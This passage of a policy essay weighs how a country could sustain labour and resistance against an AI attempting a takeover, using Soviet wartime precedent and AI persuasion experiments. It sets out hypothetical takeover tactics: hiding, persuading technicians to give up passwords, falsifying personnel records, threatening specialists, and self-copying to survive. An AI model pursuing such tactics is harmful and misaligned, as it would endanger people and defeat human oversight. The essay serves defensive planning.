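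An AI could also delay resistance by hiding. In the RAND exercises, players who blamed China for the attack wanted to prepare to fight China, while those who blamed an AI wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they could not do both. Soviet hatred of the invaders took many months to build, even though everyone could see who the invaders were.

### What the persuasion experiments suggest

AI can be very persuasive when people agree to talk with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policies in typed conversations. The AI systems shifted views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, some of them world champions. In another test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence,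 compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

The advantage came from the amount of information the AI could supply. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Among people the researchers contacted again, the effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

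Hidden persuasion has worked far less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. This moved support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The topic never came up for about 40 percent of the people with the covert chatbot.

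Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on average. If the whole effect came from the 60 percent who saw the topic, it moved them by about 0.057, which is about a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation.

In a war, though, people would talk about the war all the time. Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favorably, which shifted their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. Covert persuasion about a war might have an effect closer to that. But none of the participants thought they were talking to an enemy, and a government under attack by an AI would presumably have taken most chatbots offline.

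An AI would probably gain more by persuading a few insiders to help it than by turning a whole workforce against the war. Persuasion that fades within months is a poor way to keep a workforce disloyal, but a technician needs to be persuaded only once to hand over a password.

### Digital records and runaway workers

A government today could find many runaway workers without the mass document checks that Soviet police relied on. A runaway who took another job would appear in tax or payroll records, and his phone or bank card would show roughly where he was. No study of a hostile AI seems to address this use of records, so what follows is also inference.

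Better detection would allow milder punishment. If the police caught nine runaways in ten, instead of about one in six as at the Uralmash plant, the average punishment per runaway would be the same with a penalty less than a fifth as severe. A fine might then deter as many people as several months in prison. Employers would also find it harder to hide runaways.

Digital enforcement works only while the records are safe. A hostile AI with access to them could erase deserters' files or mark loyal engineers as deserters, so that the police arrested the people a plant needed most. It could also use location data to find and threaten specialists. If the government shut the networks down to prevent this, police would have to check papers at railway stations, as the Soviet police did, but with fewer paper documents to check. Digital enforcement would therefore be most reliable early in a conflict,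 or in one where the AI had failed to get into government systems.

### Why the Soviet precedent may be too pessimistic

Rich countries have more to spare than the Soviet Union did, so they could defend themselves with much less suffering, at least while their tractors and fuel supplies worked. They could also prepare by installing manual controls at power stations, storing grain and printing lists of essential workers. These measures cost money but don't require imprisoning anyone. Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations might deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because it would be less sure of succeeding.

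In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that an AI set on human extinction would have to control key physical systems, get people to help it and be able to survive without them. He adds that humans are adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. But defeating a country is easier than causing human extinction. Germany could have conquered the Soviet Union and left most of its people alive, and an AI could take over a country in the same way.

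Many of the workers needed for such a defense would be electricians, network engineers, farmers and nurses, and most of them already do these jobs. Governments might have to stop some from leaving and ask others to work longer hours, much as Britain did. Governments would have less reason to send millions of untrained people across the country, the part of the Soviet labor draft that worked worst.

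### Why it may be too optimistic

The Soviet Union had advantages that a country under attack by an AI might lack. German troops never reached the Urals, but an AI could be in computers in every region on the first day. Soviet factory directors could usually trust that a telegram from Moscow was genuine, while a manager today who got an order to stop production might have no way of knowing who had sent it.

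The lack of outside help would be a more serious difference. The Soviet Union, Britain and Ukraine all relied on allies, but if an AI attacked every rich country at once, none could spare much for the others. A society could then have to choose between harsher coercion and collapse, a choice that aid helped the Soviet Union avoid.

The German army also wore out because it lost men and tanks faster than Germany could replace them. But an AI could copy itself onto any suitable computer, so destroying one copy might gain very little. When Germany surrendered, the Soviet government knew it could begin to send people home. A government that had contained an AI, by contrast, might never be sure that no copy had survived, so it would have to decide without proof when to turn the networks back on and let workers leave their jobs.
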